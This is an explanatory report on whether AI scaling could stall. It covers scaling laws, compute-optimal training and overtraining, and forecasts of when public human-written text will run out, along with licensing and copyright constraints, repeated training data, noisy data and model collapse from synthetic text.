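# Could limits to AI scaling halt progress, and what would that do to competition among the leading labs?

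## What would count as a scaling limit?

AI scaling means making AI models more capable by training them with more computing power on more data. It has been the main strategy of the companies that build the strongest language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it needs inputs that keep growing. Sceptics expect one of those inputs to run short. Some also predict that progress would then stop, that smaller rivals would catch up, and that the few firms that dominate the market would lose their hold on it. These are separate claims, and people use the word "limit" to mean quite different things when they discuss them.

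### How a language model learns

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because a program that predicts a text well needs very little extra information to reconstruct it.

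Developers score the result by pretraining loss, the model's average error on text it has not seen. A loss of 1.8, in the usual units, means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 17%. That is as much uncertainty as a choice between six equally likely tokens. Perplexity expresses the same measurement as this number of tokens, here about six.

The second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it according to a score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, among other things. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on RL. A developer could therefore use RL to make its models much better at mathematics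 without changing their pretraining loss.

Progress has three sources. Two are physical enough: data, and compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. The third is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods or better-prepared data that reach the same capability with less compute. Since a better method works much like a bigger computer, researchers multiply the two together:

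effective compute = algorithmic multiplier × physical compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses this product to forecast what models can do. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives some rough growth rates. It takes the physical compute of the largest training runs to grow 5-fold a year, with cheaper hardware contributing a factor of 1.4 and higher spending the rest. Better algorithms multiply that by another 2.8, so effective compute grows 14-fold a year. On those figures, it would still grow almost 4-fold a year if every lab froze its budget. The algorithmic factor is the least certain, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, puts it at about 6.

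Data and algorithmic progress are also hard to separate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text collections cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. At least at small scale, much of what the field calls algorithmic progress may come from choosing better training text.

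### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as model size, data and compute grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They fitted a curve that heads towards zero, while noting that real performance would have to flatten out before it got there. The version now in common use builds that flattening in:

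loss = floor + k × compute^(−a)

The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The constant k sets the scale and depends on the text and the units. The exponent a determines how quickly the loss approaches the floor as compute grows, and it is small. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give 0.155 and 0.178 for two fits to the same experiments.

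Take the lower value. Ten times the compute multiplies the gap by 10^(−0.155), which is about 0.70, so 30% of the gap disappears. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of what is left, which is a smaller amount. Halving the gap takes almost 90 times the compute. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use (k = 1070 and a floor of 1.7), the law gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gap above the floor | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
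|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.291 | 1.99 | – |
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 1.90 | 0.087 |
| 10^25 | 0.143 | 1.84 | 0.061 |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 1.80 | 0.043 |
| 10^27 | 0.070 | 1.77 | 0.030 |

Every row costs ten times as much as the one above it and buys less.

The last column is not a forecast of capability. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, scored 47 models on a broad set of question-answering and reasoning tests, and found that as loss got lower, smaller falls in loss produced larger gains in accuracy. The whole table is also an extrapolation, because the training runs behind the fit used at most about 5 × 10^22 operations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, classes the law as a local empirical model with different slopes in different regimes, not as a theorem.

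### Chinchilla, and why developers moved past it

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Labs followed this approach with models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

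Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that large language models of the time were trained on far too little text for their size, and that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had the same compute budget as the earlier model Gopher but fewer parameters (70 billion) and more training text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

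The reason is easiest to see in the longer form of the scaling law, which splits the gap above the floor into two parts:

loss = floor + A/N^α + B/D^β

One part of the gap shrinks as the model grows, and the other shrinks as the text grows. The best constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the curve after finding that the original team's fitting software had stopped too early. With these constants, Gopher's gap is about 0.05 from limited size plus 0.13 from limited text. Chinchilla's gap is smaller, with about 0.08 from each. The refitted curve also puts the best balance at around 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio at which Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla. Pearce and Song trace most of the error in the 2020 advice to the earlier team's leaving some parameters out of its count and working with very small models.

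By the same formula, a shortage of text would in effect raise the floor. If a developer could never get more than 1.4 trillion tokens, the text part of the gap would never fall below 0.075, however large the model or the computer.

The 20-to-1 ratio is now mostly of historical interest, because it minimises the compute used in training and ignores the compute used afterwards. A trained model needs about 2 × N operations for every token it processes, so a smaller model saves money on every request. Sardana and colleagues consider a developer who wants the quality of a balanced 30-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text gives the same quality and cuts total compute by 28%. Researchers call this overtraining, although the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers do it deliberately.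 Sardana and colleagues trained their smallest model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling, though more slowly than a fit to ordinary runs would predict.

By September 2026, frontier models were up to 100 times overtrained by the Chinchilla standard, according to Patel and Han. RL is part of the reason, because it requires running the model an enormous number of times during training.

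Overtraining also makes the data problem worse. At 10^26 operations, the 20-to-1 ratio of tokens to parameters calls for about 18 trillion tokens. At 2,000 to 1, or "100 times overtrained," the same compute uses about 180 trillion. Developers have been using more text to save compute, which makes text the likelier of the two to run short.

### Three meanings of "limit"

Scaling could reach a limit if an input ran out. Text is the usual candidate, though electricity, chips and money are others. A December 2024 feature in Nature reported Epoch AI's projection that a typical training set would match the whole stock of public online text by around 2028. When an input runs out, one quantity in the formula stops growing while the others may continue to grow, so the effect on progress depends on what can replace the missing input.

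One possible limit is diminishing returns. In this case no input is missing and further improvement is always possible, but each step costs more than the last, as the table above shows. Progress stops only when a funder decides that another tenfold increase in scale is not worth paying for, and that decision depends on revenue as much as on the scaling exponent.

A scaling limit can also be a minimum error that no model can get below. Text is not fully predictable, so even an ideal predictor makes errors. Pearce and Song give the example of the first token in a document, which a model can at best guess from overall frequencies. Hoffmann and colleagues identify this minimum with the entropy of natural text, meaning its inherent unpredictability.

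Nobody knows very well where this floor is. The original Chinchilla fit puts it at 1.69 and the corrected one at 1.82, from largely the same data. In the table, a model trained with 10^26 operations has a predicted loss of 1.80, which is already below the corrected floor. Sardana and colleagues got fitted floors from 0.17 to 1.45, depending on how many of their long training runs they included. Any claim that models are about to hit the floor depends on this uncertain estimate.

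The floor also applies to only one task, predicting a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues, whose argument rests on diminishing returns, say they are unsure whether it carries over to reinforcement learning and to synthetic data (training text that a model produces), because these change what the model is learning. A model could predict web pages almost perfectly and still have much to learn about proving theorems.

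### A stall is not a plateau

A stall is a period when one input or one measure barely improves. A plateau is a lasting halt or sharp slowdown in the best models' capability gains, whatever their source. Telling them apart requires a measure of capability that does not depend on pretraining loss.

The most useful measure for this purpose is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Individual benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as scores approach full marks, which makes long comparisons difficult. ECI addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. It uses the results of models that took the same tests to estimate how hard each test is, and gives higher scores to models that do well on the harder ones. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, and it has no maximum.

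Only differences between scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are meaningful. When the index launched, a 5-point difference corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is how long a task an AI agent can complete half the time. The index inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks because developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do this more aggressively. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the leading ones than they are.

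The distinction has already mattered, because someone watching only pretraining loss in 2025 could have concluded that progress was ending while capabilities were improving faster than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that the loss of OpenAI's models fell only slowly from 2022 through 2025, and has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when the labs turned to RL. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described the slowdown in ever-larger pretraining runs as "a pause, not a halt", and attributed it to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of turning compute into performance.

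### The argument in five steps

The full case, from a scaling limit to a different AI industry, goes like this:

1. An input to training runs out.
2. Nothing replaces it.
3. The capability of the best models stops rising.
4. Followers catch up with the leaders.
5. Market structure changes: the number of competing firms, their shares, the ease of entry and who earns the profit.

Each step can fail even if all the earlier ones hold. If each had a 70% chance of holding given the ones before, the whole chain would have about a 17% chance.

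Pretraining could keep improving after text runs out if something else takes its place. Patel and Han say to watch synthetic data. If it adds little, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, though they have no active reason to think this will happen. Even if pretraining stalled, capability could still rise through RL or better algorithms, as it did from 2024. Followers could stay behind even if capability stopped rising, if the leaders' advantage lies in methods or data that others cannot copy. And followers could match the leaders' models without taking their customers, who may care more about price, reliability or the software they already use.

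The later steps can also happen without the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues expect followers to close most of the gap purely because returns shrink, even though the leaders spend more every year and no input runs out.

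## How much human-written training data is left?

Most forecasts of a text shortage go back to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), which estimated how much public human-written text exists and when training sets would grow large enough to use all of it. The team, based mainly at Epoch AI, rewrote the paper in 2024, and that version produced the dates people now quote, 2026 to 2032. The method needs only a stock of usable text, the size of the largest training set and a yearly growth rate, so anyone can redo the calculation and see which number matters most.

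### Counting the public web

The team estimated the size of the web from Google's result counts. They measured what share of pages in a clean sample of the web contained each of 100 words, then looked up how many results Google reported for each word. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The index holds an estimated 510 trillion tokens in total, or roughly 2,000 a page.

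This estimate is uncertain, partly because the team used the result counts that Google supplies to programmers, which are about twice as high as the counts on its ordinary search page. The sample may also lean towards English, though the team calculates that correcting for this would multiply the total by at most 2.25.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that only 10% to 40% of web text is still usable for training after careful filtering. They multiply that amount by 3 to 5 because a model can learn from reading the same text several times (the next section looks at how far that goes). The low ends of both ranges give 153 trillion tokens, and the high ends give 1,020 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, the institute's summary of the revised paper, gives an estimate of about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

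The 300 trillion figure already includes repeated training on the same text, so it corresponds to only about 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct text.

### What changed between the two versions

The 2022 version was much more pessimistic about high-quality text, in which it included books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and selected web pages. It estimated the stock at about 9 trillion words and projected that developers would exhaust it before 2026, while ordinary web text would run out between 2030 and 2050.

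Other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than hand-picked collections, which raised the estimated stock of good text about fivefold. Experiments in which models trained on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of 2 to 5. Together, these findings raise the old figure of about 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, which accounts for most of the new estimate.

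In 2022 the team estimated that training sets were doubling every 15.8 months, or growing about 1.7-fold a year. By 2024 its estimate had risen to 2.4-fold a year, which would use up the data sooner. At the old rate, the new, larger stock would have lasted until about 2030.

The early forecast came true in a way. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, more than the whole stock of good text by the 2022 definition. Nothing dramatic happened, because by then developers had better filters and were counting more of the web as good text. The stock of usable text depends partly on how well developers can filter it, so better filters would enlarge it again.

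### Working the sum

If the stock stays fixed and training sets grow by a constant factor, the time until they meet is:

years = ln(stock ÷ largest training set) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, one-twentieth of the stock of 300 trillion tokens of human-written text. If training sets grow 2.4-fold a year from April 2024, they will be as large as the stock in late 2027, 3.4 years later (ln(20) ÷ ln(2.4)). The stock also grows, by less than 10% a year according to Nature. Allowing for the full 10% adds about five months and moves the date to early 2028, which agrees with the paper's median year.

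The compute formula from the previous section gives some independent support for this growth rate. For a model with the balanced ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it rearranges to D = √(20C/6), where D is the number of training tokens and C is training compute. Text use therefore rises with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, text use grows about 2.2-fold, close to the observed 2.4-fold.

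Changing the inputs gives the following dates, with the stock held fixed in each case.

| Assumption | Stock (trillion tokens) | Growth per year | Years from April 2024 | Text runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 300 | 2.4× | 3.4 | late 2027 |
| Low end of the stock estimate | 100 | 2.4× | 2.2 | mid-2026 |
| Stock three times larger | 900 | 2.4× | 4.7 | late 2028 |
| Growth halved | 300 | 1.55× | 6.8 | early 2031 |
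| Both of the last two | 900 | 1.55× | 9.4 | 2033 |

"Halved" here means that training sets double every 19 months instead of every nine and a half. Tripling the world's supply of text would delay the date it runs out by 15 months, while halving the growth rate would double the wait. The size of the web therefore matters much less than the argument over it suggests, since even the tenfold uncertainty in the stock only moves the date between mid-2026 and early 2029.

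The later years of the published range come mostly from uncertainty about demand for data. The forecast gives half its weight to a projection based on compute, in which growth slows after about 2030 as chips, power and money become harder to find.

Overtraining would instead bring the date forward, because it uses the same compute to train on more text. Epoch AI calculates that the date would be 2027 with fivefold overtraining, and that hundredfold overtraining would have used up the stock by 2025.

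### What developers were using in 2026

The forecast is hard to check because the firms with the largest training runs have stopped publishing the sizes of their training sets. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them. On size, it reports only that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, and it repeats Epoch AI's range of 2026 to 2032 without a newer estimate.

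Chinese and Korean developers publish more about their training data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained its larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens, or about one pass through the corpus. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model with a strong emphasis on Korean, gives a figure of 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from Nemotron, a data collection that Nvidia publishes. Motif's tokens are unusually long, and its developers estimate that the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens by other firms' counting methods.

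If the largest training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would have reached about 100 trillion by mid-2026. DeepSeek's has 33 trillion. Growth from 15 to 33 trillion is about 1.4-fold a year, and at that pace the stock of human-written data would last until about 2032. But that rate comes from only two models, made by different companies, and DeepSeek does not have the biggest computers. V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token, so its training took about 10^25 operations. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the much older GPT-4 took around five times as many.

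The leading labs could be using far more text, up to the roughly 180 trillion tokens that Patel and Han's overtraining figure implies at 10^26 operations. The good public web contains only 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens, so a lab training on 180 trillion would have to repeat text, generate some, or add material not included in that total. If the leading labs are training this way, they may have already used most of the public stock, and the shortage would have begun while their models were still improving. Nobody outside those companies can confirm this.

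Even DeepSeek's openly reported corpus of 33 trillion tokens equals between a third and just over half of the estimated distinct text, although some of the corpus, such as code and material for training agents, may come from outside ordinary web pages.

New human writing will not replenish the stock quickly. Epoch AI found no clear growth in Google's index over the decade it examined, possibly because old pages disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, or because Google caps the index. Even if the web does grow, the supply of human text may not grow with it. According to an analysis by the firm Graphite, cited by Stanford HAI, AI systems wrote more than half of newly published online articles from January 2025 onwards. DeepSeek now filters mass-produced machine text out of its web data.

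### Text that exists but is closed

The estimate counts text that a search engine can see. Developers may not be allowed to use it.

Website owners can restrict the crawlers that collect training text, either with instructions in the site's code or through their terms of use. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group led by the MIT researcher Shayne Longpre that audits AI training data, measured these restrictions in three widely used text collections. Nature reported that the restricted share of tokens in the best and most heavily used sources rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024.

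That is a remarkable jump for one year, but it measures what sites forbid. A crawler can ignore such instructions, and a company that copied a site in 2022 still has the copy. By the same calculation, losing a third of the entire stock would bring the date forward by less than six months. If 90% vanished, the remaining 30 trillion tokens would be less than DeepSeek has already used. Blocking would have to spread much further than the 2024 counts to cause a shortage, though it could reduce the quality of the data sooner, since the best sources are closing fastest.

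Some owners would rather sell their text to AI companies. Fortune (2024) reported that these companies were racing to secure high-quality text and sometimes paying for it. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, agreed in May 2025 to license its content to Amazon for training. Stanford HAI notes that Meta was reportedly holding similar talks with news organisations by mid-2025.

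These deals buy permission, quality and recent material, but not much volume. Villalobos and colleagues considered an extreme case in which a developer hires 10 million people to type 40 words a minute, eight hours a day. In a year they would produce 70 trillion words, or nearly 90 trillion tokens, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paying people to write makes sense for medical reasoning or rare languages, but it can't replace the web.

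The law on training AI with copyrighted work remains unsettled, and the most important recent decision is narrower than some headlines suggested. On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, a legal search start-up. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, it was the first US appeals court to address whether training an AI system can be fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

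Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each case. Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge temporarily hearing its case against Ross in Delaware's federal district court, held in February 2025 that Ross infringed copyright by using 2,243 headnotes, after first leaning the other way, the ABA Journal reported. The appeals court agreed that the headnotes are protected and that Ross's use was not fair. Ross's product answered legal questions with quotations from judicial opinions and did not show headnotes to customers, so the infringement lay in how Ross built the system.

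The ruling's reach is limited. Ross was building a direct competitor to the service whose text it used, and its system did not generate text, a point the law firm Jenner & Block stressed about the 2025 decision. The Third Circuit itself called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. The court's decisions bind only the federal courts of Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, while many of the lawsuits against chatbot developers are in New York and California.

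Lawyers with a stake in the outcome disagree about the ruling. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues that the court's reasoning carries over to generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. If other courts extend the ruling to chatbots, the amount of text that US developers can use without paying would fall sharply. For now, the ruling removes a few thousand headnotes from a stock of trillions of tokens.

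### What lies outside the count

Public text is a small part of what people write, which is itself a small part of what they record. The 2024 paper gives rough estimates of the amount of private text and non-text data, converted to equivalent text tokens.

| Supply | Estimate (trillion tokens) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram | 760 | posts per user, scaled up by each site's share of web traffic |
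| Messaging apps | over 1,000 | 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps |
| Email | 625 a year | assumes that one email in ten is unique |
| Photographs | a few hundred | about 30 tokens per picture, ten years of pictures |
| Online video | about 1,000 | about 30 tokens per second |
| Astronomy and genomics | about 1,000,000 | raw file size, highly repetitive |

These are rough estimates, and some of the arithmetic is shaky. For chat messages, the team converted words to tokens the wrong way round, getting 4.5 tokens from a 5.66-word message instead of about 7. For video, the stated inputs give YouTube about 300 trillion tokens, but the paper reports 100 trillion. None of this changes much, because a threefold error in the stock moves the date when the data runs out by only 15 months.

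Privacy, quality and access limit the use of private text more than its quantity does. Using people's messages without consent would seriously breach their privacy and invite lawsuits. Much of the text is of poor quality, and rival companies hold it in separate collections. The team estimates that adding the text from all the closed platforms and messaging apps would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, and no single developer could get all of that text.

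Companies can, however, use some of what their own customers produce. Meta trains AI on audio and images from its virtual-reality headsets, while Zoom's terms of service rule out training on customers' calls. Chatbot prompts are a newer source. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* puts ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If the average prompt were 50 words, which is a guess, that would be about 57 trillion tokens a year, more than DeepSeek's whole corpus. Many prompts are trivial or near-duplicates, but they show what people want from a model and where it went wrong, which web pages do not.

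OpenMined, a non-profit that promotes ways of using private data, also estimates that AI has used less than 0.01% of all data, with more than 180 zettabytes left. Bytes are a poor measure of useful training data, because a night of security-camera footage takes up far more of them than an encyclopaedia. The entire 300 trillion tokens would fit in about 1.3 petabytes, less than a hundred-millionth of the 180 zettabytes.

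Video has the same problem. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through sight as a language model gets from 10^13 tokens of text. If the seven billion image sensors made in 2020 all ran constantly, they could record about 1,000 times the web's existing video in a year. But there is little evidence of how much a model would learn from that video about law or chemistry. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which training on text together with another type of data helped with both. They also point out that the useful part of a video may be mostly speech, which carries at most four or five tokens a second.

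Developers are adding images to their training data anyway. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a pretraining set that combines web pictures with their captions and surrounding text, which DeepSeek cleaned but otherwise left largely unchanged. This data teaches the model to interpret images, but it may not relieve a shortage of text. In 2024, the Epoch AI team thought that existing pictures and video could not prevent such a shortage.

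### What running out would do to a model

Using up the stock would not stop training. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss that more text can remove is about 0.075 at 1.4 trillion tokens, 0.024 at 33 trillion and 0.011 at 300 trillion. By this formula, most of the improvement that more text can bring has already happened. This applies to loss and is not a forecast of capability.

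A developer stuck at 300 trillion tokens could still train bigger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could improve models as much as a further hundredfold increase in compute would with unlimited text. It would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and progress would continue, ever more slowly, for three to six years before a final plateau. Epoch AI does not expect progress to reach that plateau. It notes that labs have so far spent far less on data than on computing, and expects a shortage to reverse this, which would fund the search for substitutes.

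## Can repeated text, synthetic data and reinforcement learning replace new human text?

A developer's cheapest substitute for new text is to train again on the text it already has. This uses more computing power but needs no new licences or crawling, and researchers have measured fairly well how much each extra pass helps. Synthetic data and reinforcement learning could do much more to replace new text, but the evidence for them is patchier.

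### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models on limited amounts of text. One model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

The team fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

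effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15))]

Here U is the number of distinct tokens and r is the number of repeats after the first pass. The constant 15 comes from the experiments and sets how quickly repeats lose their value.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent passes of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16 |

Under this formula, repetition can therefore never make a collection worth more than 16 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues used a multiplier of 3 to 5 to reach their 300 trillion tokens. That corresponds to between three and six passes, which looks cautious by this table.

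The lower rows are less reliable because the formula assumes that extra passes never do harm. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their formula badly underestimated the final loss of models trained for 44 passes.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats directly, by training each model on fresh text as well and comparing the two. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. After that the value depended on the number of training tokens per parameter. At 5 tokens per parameter, repeats were worth nothing by the eighth pass, while at 300 they still kept about 65% of their value. The number of passes at which the average repeat falls to half the value of fresh text is roughly:

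passes = 2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

This gives five or six passes at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and about 17 at 2,000 tokens per parameter, the ratio implied by Patel and Han's "100 times overtrained". So overtraining, which uses up text faster, may also make repetition work better, although 2,000 is well outside the range Chai and Xiong tested.

They also found that, with a fixed collection of text, loss fell as models grew and made more passes over it, reached a minimum, and then rose with any further compute. For 500 million distinct tokens, the minimum came at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, or about three distinct tokens per parameter. This seems to conflict with the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that bigger models could keep improving for years on a fixed stock of text.

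If the minimum were three distinct tokens per parameter at every scale, 60 trillion distinct tokens would support a model of 20 trillion parameters, which would take about 4 × 10^28 operations to train. This estimate extrapolates from a small experiment by a factor of more than 100,000, so it might be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

### Using noisier text

Developers can also get more training data by filtering out less text. They usually filter web pages heavily, and one well-known filter keeps about 1% of the original crawl. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested training without a filter. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of various sizes on each until the loss stopped improving or their computing budget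 ran out.

The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but the best results once models had at least 330 million parameters and trained for long enough. A filtered collection is smaller, so a large model has to go through it many times, and the repeats stop helping before the model has finished learning.

When the researchers then added junk on purpose, documents made of random letters did little harm to large models, and real documents with their words shuffled helped. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" near "Paris", and a big enough model can learn that connection without learning to write scrambled sentences. Small models don't have the spare capacity to keep scrambled and normal text apart.

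False statements that look like good text would be more harmful than gibberish. In a small sample of exam topics, Mohri and colleagues found more than ten times as many web pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it.

None of this is practical yet. The team estimates that training on the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on a filtered version only at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 it uses as the best estimate for a frontier pretraining run. The minimum extrapolated from Chai and Xiong is about 75 times that frontier figure. The whole crawl would also provide only 2.4 to 4 times as much distinct text as the good part of the web, enough to delay the shortage by roughly a year to a year and a half.

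Filtering and repeating text still works better at smaller scales. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German text, found that small models did better with many passes over a small, carefully chosen collection than with a larger, more varied one, even well past four passes. This is compatible with the results of Mohri and colleagues, who also found that filters help when compute is short.

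Repetition works in later training too. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, when teaching models from long worked solutions, repeating the examples could beat adding new ones at equal compute. Changing the type of model may also help. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion language models, which fill in a passage gradually instead of from left to right, learn more from repeated text than standard models.

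Many languages reached this point long ago. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one multilingual collection leaves only about 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. Developers who train models in those languages already have to repeat text, add text from languages that have more of it, or generate new text.

### How model collapse happens

AI models can easily generate large amounts of text. OpenAI said in early 2024 that its models were producing 100 billion words a day. Nature calculated that this came to more than 36 trillion words a year, about the size of a large training set at the time. The concern is how training on this output affects models.

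Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the problem model collapse. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. A developer trains a model on human text in which some fact appears in one sentence out of a million.
2. The model learns the frequencies perfectly and writes a million sentences of its own. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, simply through bad luck in sampling.
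3. The developer trains a second model on those sentences alone. If the fact is missing, the second model gives it no probability at all, and nothing in later rounds can bring it back.
4. Each new round loses more rare items, and common ones take up the space.

If this goes on forever, only one output remains. An output that began with a 1% share of the text has a 1% chance of being the one that remains.

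This version assumes that the model learns perfectly, but real models add two other kinds of error. A model may be too simple to represent the pattern in its data, and the training procedure may have its own biases. The next model then learns those errors as if they were facts.

The team tested this by further training OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then generated a replacement dataset, the team trained the next version on that, and so on for nine generations. When the replacement data included none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting level of 34, meaning the model predicted text less accurately. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

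When the team kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly. The experiment was also harsher than normal practice because it generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which removes unusual phrasing before any training, and because nobody checked the output before the next model learned from it.

### Adding synthetic text to human text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the alarming results came from replacing human text with synthetic text in each generation, whereas new text on the internet accumulates alongside the old. They trained a series of language models both ways. Loss rose steadily when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data.

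In simple linear models, if synthetic data replaces the old data, each generation adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If the synthetic data is added to the old data instead, new errors make up a smaller and smaller part of the collection, and the error contributed by generation i shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error is bounded.

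Adding synthetic data avoids model collapse only if the original data stays in the training set. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on a growing set of only synthetic text, the models still got worse, though more slowly than when each new set replaced the last. In the linear model, the error added by generation i shrinks as 1/i, but the total still grows without limit.

Their language models were tiny, with 9 to 125 million parameters, and trained on short stories at a kindergarten reading level. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. In a separate test with images of faces, error kept rising slowly even when the data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a review of self-improving AI, still describes collapse as a serious limit that larger models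 don't fix and that even a small share of synthetic data can trigger.

Adding synthetic text to human text probably won't ruin a model, but avoiding collapse is little evidence that the model will improve. A model that writes a million paragraphs from what it has already learned adds no new information about the world, although it may put old information in a form that is easier to learn. New information has to come from something outside the model, such as a proof checker, a compiler or an experiment.

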